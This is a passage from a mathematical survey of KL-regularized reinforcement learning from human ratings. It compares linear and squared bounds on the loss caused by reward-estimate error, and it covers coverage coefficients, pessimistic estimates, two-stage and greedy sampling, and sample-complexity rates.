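The main text of their paper and the restatement in the appendix both omit the factor t from this equality, which makes it wrong. In the example with an estimated difference of 1.2, η · Var_{π_t}(Δ) stays between 0.0071 and 0.0079 along the whole path, about twice the gap of 0.0037, so no intermediate policy satisfies the printed version. With the factor included, the equality holds at t ≈ 0.49.

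Their upper bound still holds. The proof in their Appendix C.2 keeps the factor until the last line, where dropping it can only increase the right-hand side because t ≤ 1. The proof of their main sample-size theorem starts from that upper bound, so the slip does not affect the theorem.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues reuse the argument in their Lemma 2.14 and state only the inequality, gap ≤ η · E_{π_t}[Δ²] for some t. The inequality is correct, but their proof applies the mean value theorem to each prompt separately and then averages as if t were the same for all prompts, although each could need a different t. Applying the theorem after averaging, as the 2024 proof does, fixes this and gives the same bound.

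In their proof for other penalties, a constant goes missing again. Their appendix sets the gap equal to the second derivative of F in the direction Δ at some intermediate reward. Taylor's theorem gives half of that. For the KL penalty the correct statement is

gap = (η/2) · Var_{π_s}(Δ) for some s between 0 and 1

In the example, s is about 0.67. Because F is convex, its second derivative is never negative, so omitting the factor of 1/2 loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

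Because the final inequality in both papers uses the mean square of the error instead of its variance, adding the same constant to every reward estimate for a prompt can change the bound. In the example, if the estimate is 0.2 too high for A and exactly right for B, the mean square is about 0.03 and the bound is roughly eight times the gap. If the estimate is 0.1 too high for A and 0.1 too low for B, the policy and the gap are the same, but the mean square is 0.01. Subtracting the best offset for each prompt from the errors before squaring removes this dependence.

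Liu bounds the gap by the variance under the learned policy alone. In the notation used here, the result is

gap ≤ (3η/4) · Var_π̂(Δ), provided that η · |Δ(a)| ≤ 1/2 for every response

Liu calls this a Bennett-type bound, after an inequality that uses the variance of a bounded variable to limit its exponential moments. A bound of this form follows from the exact formula with E_π̂. Under the stated condition, the exponent −η(Δ − E_π̂[Δ]) never exceeds 1, and exp(y) ≤ 1 + y + 0.72y² for y ≤ 1. The linear term averages to zero under π̂, so the gap is at most about 0.72 · η · Var_π̂(Δ), slightly better than the constant 3/4.

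Every form of this bound needs a limit on the size of the error. Suppose two responses, A and B, have equal true rewards, η = 1 and π0 is uniform, but the estimate puts A ahead by 10. The learned policy then almost always chooses A, so a developer who samples only from that policy would see almost no variation in the error. Three quarters of the error's variance under this policy is 0.003, while the suboptimality is 0.69.

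When the condition holds, a variance can be much more informative than the spread. Suppose the learned policy produces a certain response 1% of the time, the estimate overrates that response by 0.5, and every other reward is correct. With η = 1 the actual gap is 0.0011. Liu's bound gives 0.0019, and ηω²/8 gives 0.031. In the two-response example, where the error affects most of what the policy produces, the order is reversed:

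| Upper bound | Source | Value when A is 0.2 too high and B is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| η·E_{π_t}[Δ²], some t | Zhao and colleagues; Zhao, Ji and colleagues | about 0.03 |
| (3η/4)·Var_π̂(Δ) | Liu | 0.0053 |
| ηω²/8 | Hoeffding's lemma | 0.0050 |
| exact gap | integral formula | 0.0037 |

These constants do not affect how the loss scales with the error, but they matter for predicting the actual loss. Doubling the constant in the bound doubles the number of samples needed to guarantee a given loss.

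A similar quadratic inequality is also central to Hong and colleagues' analysis of misspecified reward models. They call it a "Gibbs quadratic self-bounding inequality" and, for sequential problems, combine it with a second step that converts squared errors in long-run values into squared errors in one-step predictions. They measure misspecification by ζ, the largest error that the best reward model in the class makes on any prompt and response.

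If the developer finds that best model, the spread ω is at most 2ζ, so the formula for the gap gives a remaining loss of at most ηζ²/2. With η = 1 and ζ = 0.1, this bound is 0.005, whereas the linear bound is 0.2. However, the fitted model may not be the best one in the class. Least squares minimizes the average squared error over the rated responses, so the fitted model's maximum error can be larger than ζ.

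## When does the squared bound apply, and when is the linear one tighter?

The linear bound, gap ≤ ω, and the squared bound, gap ≤ ηω²/8, both hold for every inverse temperature and every reward error. The gap is therefore at most the smaller of the two:

gap ≤ min{ ω, ηω²/8 }

The squared bound is tighter than the linear one when ηω < 8 and looser when ηω > 8. The two are equal at ηω = 8, where the error can change the relative odds of two responses by a factor of up to exp(8), about 3,000. The linear bound is therefore tighter only if the error can change those odds by a larger factor.

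One can use the smaller of the two bounds for each prompt, so the average gap is at most the average of min{ω(x), ηω(x)²/8} over prompts. This helps when the estimate is good on most prompts and poor on a few.

### The same error under weaker penalties

Suppose π0 is uniform over two responses, A and B. A's true reward is 0.1 higher than B's, but its estimated reward is 0.1 lower, so ω = 0.2. The gap is then 0.1 · tanh(0.05η). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its argument when the argument is small and close to 1 when it is large.

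| η | ηω | gap | ηω²/8 | ω |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.046 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.096 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

At η = 100 the penalty has little effect on the policy. The optimal policy chooses A with probability 0.99995, and the learned policy chooses B with the same probability. The loss is almost the entire reward difference of 0.1. The linear bound is 0.2 and the squared bound is 0.5. As η increases further, the loss stays close to 0.1, while the squared bound grows without limit.

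The linear bound is twice the loss here because a smaller error would have been enough to rank B above A. If A is truly better by 0.17 and the estimate puts B ahead by only 0.03, with the same error spread of 0.2 and η = 100, the loss is 0.16, closer to the linear bound of 0.2.

No problem with these values of η and ω has a loss much above 0.16. In the exact formula from the previous section, gap = (1/η) · log E_π̂[exp(−η(Δ − E_π̂[Δ]))], the right-hand side is largest when the error takes only its two extreme values. Maximizing over their probabilities gives the largest possible gap:

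(1/η) · (z − 1 − log z), where z = ηω / (1 − exp(−ηω))

The next table multiplies everything by η, so that only the product ηω matters.

| ηω | η × linear bound | η × squared bound | η × largest possible gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 4.92 |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,250 | 94.4 |

The smaller of the two bounds is loosest at the crossover, where it is about 1.6 times the worst possible loss. Far from the crossover on either side, it nearly equals the worst possible loss.

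### Why no method escapes the two regimes

The learned policy is the Gibbs policy for r̂. Liu uses two cases that the learner cannot tell apart to show that no other way of using the same data can reduce the loss by more than a constant factor.

Let π0 be uniform over A and B, and suppose that A is either better than B by δ or worse by δ. The learner returns some policy that chooses A with probability q. By the variational formula, its loss is 1/η times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, which chooses A with probability σ(ηδ) in one case and σ(−ηδ) in the other. The sum of the two losses is convex in q and does not change when q and 1 − q trade places, so it is smallest at q = 1/2. At that point it equals the right-hand side of

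loss if A is better + loss if B is better ≥ (2/η) · log cosh(ηδ/2)

Here cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, and log cosh v is about v²/2 for small v and about v − log 2 for large v. The two losses therefore add up to at least about ηδ²/4 when ηδ is small, and about δ − 1.4/η when ηδ is large. Liu covers both ranges with one inequality, log cosh v ≥ 0.3 · min{v², v}.

If ηδ is small, splitting evenly between A and B loses about ηδ²/8 in each case. That equals the squared bound for an estimate that rates A and B equally, because its error has spread δ. When ηδ is large, the even split loses less than this bound. For δ = 0.1 and η = 100, the loss is 0.043 and the bound is 0.125.

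To turn this into a statement about data, suppose the learner sees n independent measurements of the reward difference, each with normal noise of variance 1. If δ = 1/(4√n), Pinsker's inequality shows that the two cases produce datasets whose distributions are within a total variation distance of 1/4. Any learner then behaves similarly in both, and the larger of its two expected losses is at least three quarters of (1/η) · log cosh(ηδ/2). Up to constant factors, this is

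min{ η/n, 1/√n }

The two expressions are equal at n = η², so the fast rate begins after roughly 100 measurements for η = 10 and roughly 10,000 for η = 100. A learner who averages the measurements makes an error of about 1/√n. Substituting ω ≈ 1/√n into min{ω, ηω²/8} gives the same two expressions, so averaging is optimal up to constants in both regimes.

### Matching rates for fixed datasets and for exploration

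Real problems have many prompts and responses. Ji and colleagues determine the best achievable rate for a fixed dataset of n noisy ratings, where π0 generated the rated responses and rewards lie between 0 and 1. There are S prompts and A possible responses to each (A is a number here). C* is an upper limit on how many times more probable π* makes any response than π0 does. Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest gap that any method can guarantee is

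- η·S·A·C*/n if η is below √(n/(S·A·C*)),
- √(S·A·C*/n) if η is above √(n/(S·A·C*)).

These are the two expressions from the two-response problem with n replaced by n/(S·A·C*), because there are S·A separate rewards to estimate and C* accounts for responses that π* favours but π0 rarely produces. At the boundary, both rates equal 1/η. With S = 10, A = 10, C* = 2 and n = 20,000, the boundary is at η = 10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap is about 0.01 at η = 1 and 0.1 at η = 10. It is still 0.1 at η = 100, where the fast-rate formula would give 1, the entire range of the rewards.

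One algorithm achieves both rates, so the learner does not have to know which regime it is in. The algorithm averages the ratings of each response, subtracts an uncertainty margin b that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of ratings, and returns the Gibbs policy for the result. Because the estimate is pessimistic, the gap is at most the smaller of 4η · E_π*[b²] and 2 · E_π*[b]. The average of b² under π* is at most about S·A·C*/n, since each prompt and response contributes at most C*/n. The average of b is therefore at most about √(S·A·C*/n).

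Ji and colleagues show that no algorithm can do better by constructing a different kind of hard problem for each regime. Under a strong penalty, π* spreads its probability over many responses, so the learner has to know all their rewards. They set the rewards of a constant fraction of the responses slightly above or below 1/2, with a difference too small to detect from the data. Each mistake adds about the same small amount to the suboptimality.

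The problems used for the weak-penalty case have several responses tied for best. A policy that maximizes raw reward may return any one of them. The KL-regularized optimum instead divides its probability among all of them in proportion to π0, however weak the penalty is. With a uniform π0 and a third of the responses tied for best, C* is about 3, whereas it would be A for a policy that always returns a single response. The weak-penalty rate contains a factor √A that the standard rate for unpenalized bandits, √(S·C*/n), does not, because C* measures coverage of a different optimal policy in each formula. In this example, both formulas give a gap of about √(A/n).

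Their strong-penalty lower bound requires η > 4 log 2, about 2.8, and their theorems cover all cases only when n and η are large compared with S, A and C*. The two-response argument above does not have these restrictions, but it does not give the dependence on S and A.

The same transition occurs when the learner chooses which responses to have rated. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total loss, which is the sum of the gaps of the policies used over T rounds with K possible actions. The algorithm adds an uncertainty margin to the estimate instead of subtracting it, which encourages the policy to try responses with few ratings. Its total loss is at most of order ηK·log²T when η is below √(T/K), and √(KT) when η is above it, up to further logarithmic factors. The corresponding lower bounds are ηK·log T and √(KT). With K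 = 100 and T = 10,000, the switch again comes at η = 10.

### Target accuracy and temperature

The results become easier to compare when they state how many samples a target gap ε requires. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, writes the fixed-dataset result as a single formula. In the notation used here, the required number of ratings is of order

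S·A·C* / (ε · max{ε, 1/η})

The linear bound is tighter when the target gap is above the temperature 1/η, and the squared bound is tighter below it. If η = 10, the temperature is 0.1, so cutting the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 takes about four times as many ratings, and cutting it from 0.02 to 0.01 takes about twice as many.

The same paper has a bound that takes the minimum separately for each response. For a single decision and an estimate that never exceeds the true reward, it reads

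gap ≤ 2 · E_π*[ min{ η·|Δ|², |Δ| } ]

Taking the smaller of η·|Δ|² and |Δ| separately for each response helps when the error is tiny on most responses and large on a few. Let η = 100, and suppose the estimate is too low by 0.5 on responses that π* produces 0.1% of the time and by 0.003 on all others. The average of η·|Δ|² is 0.026 and the average of |Δ| is 0.0035, but the average of the minimum is only 0.0014, because the rare large errors enter linearly and the common small ones quadratically.

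In the earlier paper on sequential decisions, Liu proves that the regimes also meet at ε ≈ 1/η there, and tests the prediction in a simulation. The learner makes one choice between two actions. Each action starts a run of steps that pay a reward of 1 each until the run ends at random, and the two runs have slightly different ending probabilities, which the learner has to estimate. With N samples per state-action pair, H effective steps (here 40) and temperature β = 1/η, the theory predicts a loss proportional to

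min{ √(H³/N), H³/(βN) }

Liu ran this at four temperatures, with N from 100 to 30 million and 13 gaps between the ending probabilities, and took the gap with the largest loss for each N. Each point averages 900 simulated datasets. Picking the largest of several noisy averages would overstate the loss, so Liu chose the worst gap on one batch of datasets and measured its loss on a fresh batch.

The loss fell like N^(−1/2) at first and like N^(−1) later. The fitted exponents were −0.53 on average in the slow regime and −1.01 in the fast regime, although the second comes from a single temperature, β = 3. At that temperature, the predicted switch between regimes is at H³/β², or about 7,100 samples per pair. After rescaling, the curves for the four temperatures overlapped, and the loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted formula, ignoring constant prefactors.

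The simulation supports the shape of the curve much better than the size of the theoretical constants. Liu's proof gives a leading constant of almost 190,000, whereas a separate slow-regime simulation with 40 steps measured about 0.07. Most of the simulated sample sizes are below the minimum the theorem requires, so the predicted scaling seems to hold more widely than the proof guarantees. The simulation uses the problem Liu built to prove the lower bound, so the agreement concerns the worst case, and typical problems can have much smaller losses.

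### Very weak and very strong penalties

If developers care only about raw reward and use the penalty just to make the optimization better behaved, the penalty has to shrink along with the target ε, which brings back the slow rate. Suppose π0 gives each of A responses the same probability. The policy that always returns the best response then has a KL divergence of log A from π0, so the KL-regularized optimum has an expected reward of at least the best reward minus (log A)/η. For this bound to guarantee a gap of at most ε, η must be at least (log A)/ε.

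The temperature is then at most ε/log A, which is below ε when there are three or more responses, so the target accuracy is in the slow regime. With 1,000 responses and ε = 0.01, η has to be about 690. Ignoring constants, the fast-rate formula η/ε gives 69,000 ratings and the slow-rate formula 1/ε² gives 10,000, so the squared bound does not reduce the number of ratings needed. For a language model, η has to be even larger, because log A becomes the logarithm of 1/π0(a) for the best response a, and a model gives any particular long response a tiny probability.

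Liu draws the same conclusion for sequential problems. Ji, Zhao and colleagues add that an algorithm with a small total loss on the KL-regularized objective might not have the smallest possible loss in raw reward.

At the other extreme, when η ≤ 8ε and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the developer needs no ratings because π0 is already within ε of the optimum. This follows from the previous section's bound of η/8 on the loss of π0. If the rewards span a range R instead, the condition is η ≤ 8ε/R².

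The table below gives orders of magnitude for the two-response problem with unit noise and a target gap of 0.01. The zero in the first row is exact.

| η | Measurements needed | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.08 or less | 0 | π0 is good enough |
| 1 | 100 | squared bound, η/ε |
| 10 | 1,000 | squared bound, η/ε |
| 100 | 10,000 | the two bounds agree |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | linear bound, 1/ε² |

At η = 0.08, even the optimal policy changes the relative odds of two responses by at most 8%, so training on a perfect reward would hardly improve the responses. The gap in the first row would therefore be small even if π0's responses were poor.

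## On which responses must the reward estimate be accurate?

The bounds so far take the reward error as given. In practice, people usually rate responses that π0 wrote, and a good fit makes the average of Δ² small over those responses. But the exact loss averages the variance of Δ over the policies that interpolate between π* and π̂, and these may give high probability to different responses. An error on a response that π0 almost never writes can therefore account for most of the loss.

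### A rare response with a wrong score

Suppose η = 10 and there are two responses, both with a true reward of 0, so that π* = π0. The reference policy produces one of them with probability 0.0001. The reward estimate is correct for the common response and 1 too high for the rare one, so the mean squared error under π0 is only 0.0001. But the Gibbs formula multiplies the weight of the rare response by exp(10), about 22,000, which raises it from 0.0001 to 2.2, while the common response keeps a weight of about 1. The learned policy then produces the rare response with probability 0.69, and the loss is 0.57. η times the mean squared error under π0 is only 0.001, so it does not bound the loss.

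| Error on the rare response | Mean squared error under π0 | Learned probability | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.0001 | 0.000000005 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.00027 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.000025 | 0.015 | 0.0058 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Overrating the rare response by 1 produces a loss about 57,000 times as large as underrating it by 1. The loss from underrating it cannot exceed 0.00001, however low its score falls, because at worst the policy stops generating a response that π* hardly ever generates.

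Such errors can easily arise by chance. Suppose people rate 10,000 responses from π0, with normal noise of variance 1, and the estimate for each response is its average rating. The rare response receives exactly one rating in about 37% of datasets, and a single rating is too high by 1 or more 16% of the time. So about 6% of datasets contain an error at least as bad as the one in the last row, and the expected loss is at least 0.03. The small-error formula, (η/2) · Var_π*(Δ), gives an expected loss of 0.0005. It applies only when η times the error is small. Here that requires well over η² = 100 ratings of the rare response, and so well over a million ratings in total.

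Theorists measure coverage with concentrability coefficients. All-policy concentrability is the factor C from the slow-rate argument, which limits the ratio of a response's probability under any policy being considered to its probability under π0. Single-policy concentrability, C*, is the same limit for the optimal policy alone. A plain estimate can still lead to a large loss when π0 covers the optimal policy well. In the example, C* is 1, the best possible value, but the loss is 0.57 because π̂ makes the rare response about 6,900 times as probable as π0 does.

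With rewards between 0 and 1, no Gibbs policy makes a response more than exp(η) times as probable as π0 does. This gives a crude bound of order η · exp(η) · log N_R / n on the suboptimality gap of a plain fit to π0's data. N_R is the number of candidate reward functions or, for an infinite class, the number needed to approximate every member closely. The factor exp(η) is about 2.7 at η = 1 and 22,000 at η = 10. Ji and colleagues attribute a bound of this form, for preference data, to a 2025 paper by Wu and co-authors.

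### When no response has a large error

Bounding the error on every response removes the exponential factor. A fraction t of the way from π* to π̂, the interpolating policy has changed the probability of any response by a factor of at most exp(tηω). Substituting this into the exact formula gives

gap ≤ η · Var_π*(Δ) · ∫₀¹ t · exp(tηω) dt

For ηω ≤ 1 the integral is at most 1. The variance under π* is at most C* times the variance under π0, so

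gap ≤ η · C* · Var_π0(Δ) when ηω ≤ 1

An accurate fit to π0's responses is then enough, at the price of a factor C*.

The condition ηω ≤ 1 depends on the worst error over all responses, including those that nobody has rated, so a small average error does not guarantee it. The condition also becomes stricter as the penalty weakens. At η = 10, all errors must lie within a range of 0.1. In the rare-response example, ηω is 10, the integral is about 2,000, and the bound is 2, which is worse than the linear bound of 1.

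### Two-stage sampling

Zhao and colleagues obtain the uniform guarantee from a first batch of ratings and then collect a second batch from a better policy. Their measure of coverage, D², depends on which reward functions the developer considers possible. It is the smallest number such that, for any two candidate functions f and g and any response a to any prompt x,

(f(x,a) − g(x,a))² ≤ D² · E_π0[(f − g)²]

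where the average on the right is over prompts as well as responses. If the true reward and the estimate are both candidates, the largest squared error is at most D² times the mean squared error under π0.

If the rewards of different responses are unrelated, D² is one over the smallest probability of any prompt-response pair in the data, which is 10,000 in the rare-response example. If the reward is linear in d features, ratings of some responses also determine the rewards of others, so a well-chosen π0 reduces D² to the order of d, however many responses there are.

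The algorithm works as follows:

1. π0 writes responses to m prompts, and people rate them. Least squares gives a first estimate, and the Gibbs policy for that estimate becomes the intermediate policy.
2. The intermediate policy writes responses to n new prompts, and people rate those.
3. Least squares on both batches gives the final estimate, and the algorithm returns its Gibbs policy.

After the first batch, the mean squared error under π0 is of order 1/m, ignoring logarithms. The largest squared error is of order D²/m, so m of order η²D² makes every error at most 1/η. The final estimate also uses the first batch, so its errors are at most 1/η too. Every reward function between the truth and the final estimate is therefore within 2/η of the first estimate. This difference changes the exponential weights by a factor of at most e² and the normalizing constant by at most another e². So no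 interpolating policy makes a response more than e⁴, about 55, times as probable as the intermediate policy does.

The second batch makes the mean squared error under the intermediate policy of order 1/n, and the gap is then of order η/n. Reaching a gap of ε takes n of order η/ε. The total is

η²D² + η/ε

If all ratings come from π0, the corresponding total is η · D²/ε, because D² multiplies the mean squared error at every target accuracy. In the two-stage algorithm, D² affects only the first batch, whose target error of 1/η does not depend on ε. The table compares the two totals for η = 10 and D² = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

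| Target gap ε | Ratings from π0 only | Two stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

The second stage saves ratings once ε falls below 1/η, which is also when the squared bound becomes tighter than the linear one. In the rare-response example, the first batch would need a million ratings, so people would have rated the rare response about 100 times. Its error would then be about 0.1, and the loss about 0.00001.

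Zhao and colleagues tested the preference version on synthetic prompts with five possible responses and a uniform π0. Over ten repetitions, two equal batches gave a much smaller gap than the same number of comparisons from π0 alone. However, a uniform policy covers all five responses well, so the experiment does not test the case that worries developers, in which π0 rarely produces the good responses.

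The method needs a second round of human ratings, and the developer has to know D² roughly to choose m. The result that coverage adds to the required number of ratings, rather than multiplying it, also depends on this definition of coverage. Zhao and colleagues also consider a condition that limits the ratio π(a)/π0(a) to C for all policies within a certain KL divergence of π0. The required number of ratings is then of order C · η/ε, so coverage multiplies it again. They leave open whether coverage can enter as an added term under that condition.

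### Pessimism

Without new ratings, a developer can still use the asymmetry in the first table. Zhao, Ji and colleagues use a pessimistic estimate, as Xiong and colleagues do, so that with high probability Δ is never positive. They show that the existing ratings then need to cover only the optimal policy well.

The proof follows the average squared error along the path of interpolating policies. Differentiating π_t as in the exact formula gives

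d/dt E_{π_t}[Δ²] = η · ( E_{π_t}[Δ³] − E_{π_t}[Δ²] · E_{π_t}[Δ] )

The bracket is the covariance between Δ and Δ². If Δ is never positive, write Y = −Δ for the amount by which the estimate is too low. The bracket is then −(E[Y³] − E[Y²] · E[Y]), and Jensen's inequality gives

E[Y³] ≥ E[Y²]^(3/2) ≥ E[Y²] · E[Y]

So the derivative is never positive. The path moves probability away from the most underrated responses, which are also those with the largest squared errors. The average of Δ² is therefore largest at the start of the path, under π*, and

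gap ≤ η · E_π*[Δ²]

The factor t in the exact formula improves the constant from η to η/2. If Δ is never negative, all the signs reverse, so the average squared error grows along the path. In the rare-response example, it grows from 0.0001 under π* to 0.69 under π̂.

The inequality can even be applied to an estimate that overrates some responses. Subtracting the largest error for a prompt from all the errors leaves the policy unchanged and makes every error zero or negative. Hence, for any estimate,

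gap ≤ (η/2) · E_π*[ (max Δ − Δ)² ]

In the example this bound is 5. One overrated response sets the maximum, and relative to that response the estimate underrates every other response by 1. Pessimism helps by preventing the estimate from mistakenly rating any one response far above the rest.

The size of the margin depends on how well the data determine each reward. Zhao, Ji and colleagues define D²(x,a) as the smallest constant that makes the inequality in the definition of D² hold for one particular prompt and response. Their margin is D(x,a) times a common factor of order √(log N_R / n). With high probability it is at least as large as the error of the least-squares fit, so the pessimistic estimate is too low by at most twice the margin. The squared bound then gives a gap of order

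η · D²_π* · log N_R / n

where D²_π* is the average of D²(x,a) over responses from the optimal policy. Earlier pessimistic proofs, including the one by Xiong and colleagues, needed only this kind of coverage too, but their bounds were linear in the margin.

In the rare-response example, D² is 10,000 but D²_π* is 2, because the rare response contributes 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 to the average and the common one contributes another 1. With 10,000 ratings, the margin for the rare response is at least 1 and the margin for the common one is about a hundredth of that, so the policy avoids the rare response. Avoiding it adds almost nothing to the policy's suboptimality.

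For a finite list of responses, the developer can compute the margin from how many ratings each one has. Linear reward models have a similar formula, but neural networks have only heuristic approximations. If an approximate margin is too small for even one overrated response, the policy can again incur the loss in the last row of the first table.

The experiments used ratings from several reference policies. One experiment had 100 responses with 20 random features each, and compared a uniform π0 with two policies that gave most of their probability to the worst responses. The loss differed consistently between the reference policies. A second experiment used images of handwritten digits as prompts and the ten digits as responses, and compared a uniform π0 with one that chose the digit 0 more than half the time. The losses differed considerably in small samples, but the difference vanished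 as the samples grew. If poor coverage multiplied the loss by a constant factor at every sample size, the two curves would have stayed apart on the plots' logarithmic scale, so the second experiment only partly supports the theory.

### Greedy sampling

When people can rate responses throughout training, new ratings correct overestimated rewards. In the rare-response example, the learned policy would write the rare response 69% of the time, so new ratings would soon expose the mistake. Underestimated rewards are harder to correct because the policy writes those responses less often, though the KL penalty keeps their probability above zero.

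Wang and colleagues analyse a method that relies entirely on this effect. In each round it fits the reward by least squares to all earlier ratings, samples one response from the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward, and collects a rating. It adds no bonus for uncertain responses, which is why they call it greedy sampling. Over T rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1, its total loss is with probability at least 1 − δ of order

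η · exp(2η) · log T · log(N_R · T/δ)

By the squared bound, the loss in round t is at most η times the mean squared error under some interpolating policy. That policy and all the policies from earlier rounds are Gibbs policies for rewards between 0 and 1, so the probabilities any two of them give a response differ by a factor of at most exp(2η). The mean squared error under the interpolating policy is thus at most exp(2η) times the error under each earlier policy, and so at most exp(2η) times the average error under those policies.

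Least squares keeps the sum of the errors under the t − 1 earlier policies below a constant times log(N_R · T/δ), so their average shrinks like 1/(t − 1). Summing over rounds gives the factor log T, so the average loss per round is of order 1/T up to logarithms, which is the fast rate. The bound has the same order with Bradley–Terry comparisons between a response from the current policy and one from π0.

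The greedy bound doesn't depend on a coverage coefficient or on how hard the reward class is to explore. Methods that add a bonus for uncertain responses have a bound of order η · d · log(N_R · T/δ), where d is the eluder dimension. Roughly, d is the length of the longest sequence of responses in which no reward can be determined from the earlier ones, and it can be large for flexible reward models. For T = 5,000, the greedy bound is smaller if d exceeds about 63 at η = 1 or about 3,400 at η = 3. At η = 10, the factor exp(2η) is 485 million, which makes the greedy bound too large to be useful for any realistic number of ratings.

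Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds, for values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling lost much less at small and moderate η, but the method with bonuses overtook it as η grew. This agrees with the predicted direction of the trade-off, but the problem is too small to show how the crossover depends on the eluder dimension.

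### The cost that a fixed dataset cannot avoid

No method that learns from a fixed dataset can avoid the factor C*. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove this with a problem in which π0 rarely generates a response that the optimal policy generates about half the time.

Each of S prompts has two responses. The reference policy π0 produces the rare one with probability 1/C and the common one otherwise. The rare response has a true reward of either 1/2 + δ or 1/2 − δ, and the learner is not told which. The common response has a reward of 1/2 − log(C − 1)/η, which cancels its advantage under π0. The optimal policy therefore produces the rare response with probability σ(ηδ) or σ(−ηδ), close to one half when ηδ is small.

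These are the same two optimal policies as in the two-response argument for the slow and fast rates, so the two losses again add up to at least (2/η) · log cosh(ηδ/2). But here only about n/(S·C) ratings per prompt say anything about the sign of δ. Choosing δ = √(S·C/n) makes the two cases hard to distinguish, and any learner then has a worst-case loss of order

min{ η·S·C/n, √(S·C/n) }

With η = 10, one prompt, 1,000 ratings and C = 10, people rate the rare response about 100 times and δ is 0.1. The two losses then add up to at least 0.024. If π0 wrote both responses equally often, so that C = 2, this lower bound would be 0.005. Making the response five times rarer therefore raises the unavoidable loss about fivefold.

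In terms of a target gap ε, a learner needs at least on the order of

min{ η/ε, 1/ε² } · C* · log N_R

ratings, where log N_R is of order S for this construction. The theorem requires η above 4 log 2, about 2.8, C* between 2 and exp(η/4), and a sufficiently small ε. Some upper limit on C* has to appear, since C* can never exceed exp(η) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. According to Zhao, Ji and colleagues, an earlier lower bound by Foster and co-authors showed only that the number of ratings must be at least of order C*, without multiplying it by 1/ε.

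The lower bound does not contradict the additive sample complexity of two-stage sampling. In the hard problem, an intermediate policy built from reward estimates with errors below 1/η produces the rare response a substantial fraction of the time, so the second batch contains many ratings of it. In data from π0, the rare response makes up only a fraction 1/C of the samples, however many are drawn.

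### Which measure of coverage is the right one?

The upper bound for pessimism contains D²_π*, whereas the lower bound contains C*, and either quantity can be the smaller one. Zhao, Ji and colleagues give an example with a linear reward and three responses, in which the features of the third response are the sum of the features of the first two. The reference policy almost never writes the third response, but the optimal policy writes it half the time. For η = 10, C* is about 11,000, but D²_π* is only about 3 because ratings of the first two responses also determine the reward of the third. Pessimism therefore needs few ratings in this example. This is consistent with the lower bound, which concerns the worst problem with a given C*.

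With S prompts, A responses to each and unrelated rewards, the relation is simple:

D²_π* = Σ_{x,a} π*(a|x)/π0(a|x) ≤ S·A·C*

The sum is close to this limit when the optimal policy spreads much of its probability over many responses that π0 rarely generates. The reward of each of these responses must then be learned separately, whereas C* depends only on the worst single ratio.

The sum also follows from the small-error formula. If the estimate of each reward is the average of its ratings, with unit noise, the error for a prompt and response has a variance of about one over its expected number of ratings. Substituting this gives an expected loss of about

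(η/2n) · Σ_{x,a} π*(a|x) · (1 − π*(a|x)) / π0(a|x)

once the dataset is large enough. For a specific problem, this sum predicts the loss much better than S·A·C* does.

Ji and colleagues proved matching rates for this setting, closing a wide gap between the 2025 bounds. With S = 10, A = 10 and C* = 2, the factors that multiply η/n are as follows.

| Result for finite action sets | Factor | Value |
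| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower bound, Zhao, Ji and colleagues | S·C* | 20 |
| Upper bound, Zhao, Ji and colleagues | S²·A²·C* | 20,000 |
| Both bounds, Ji and colleagues | S·A·C* | 200 |

The older upper bound is too large because the logarithm of N_R is about S·A when the rewards are unrelated. The general margin must allow, for every response at once, for the reward class's entire estimation error falling on that response. Ji and colleagues instead base each margin on the number of ratings of that response alone, which replaces one factor of S·A with a logarithm. The older lower bound is too small because its construction has only two responses per prompt, so it cannot show how much data is needed to learn many rewards.

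This result does not carry over directly to language models. They have so many possible responses that S·A·C*/n is enormous for any dataset, so a useful guarantee needs a reward model that generalizes from rated responses to unrated ones. For classes of such reward models, the upper bound still contains D²_π* while the lower bound contains C*, and Ji and colleagues leave the extension to linear and more general reward models as future work.

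## Which assumptions does the argument need, and what happens when each fails?

The bound gap ≤ ηω²/8 holds when the policy is the exact Gibbs policy of r̂ and the gap is measured on J with the same η and π0 used in training. It is useful only if the errors have a finite spread. The sample-size results also require the set of candidate reward functions to contain the true one. Real training violates all of these conditions to some degree, and the squared dependence on the error is much more robust to some violations than to others.

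### Inexact optimization

Zhao and colleagues assume an oracle that returns the exact Gibbs policy for any reward. They suggest rejection sampling and iterative preference learning as practical approximations. Suppose training returns some other policy π instead, whose value on the estimated objective is τ below the best:

τ = Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π) = (1/η) · KL(π‖π̂)

1. Split the loss of π at π̂. The first part, J(π*) − J(π̂), is at most ηω²/8.

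2. Since Ĵ and J differ by the average error, the second part is

J(π̂) − J(π) = τ + E_π[Δ] − E_π̂[Δ] ≤ τ + ω · TV(π, π̂)

3. Pinsker's inequality gives ητ ≥ 2·TV², so TV ≤ √(ητ/2).

Adding the parts gives

gap ≤ ηω²/8 + ω√(ητ/2) + τ = ( √τ + ω√(η/8) )²

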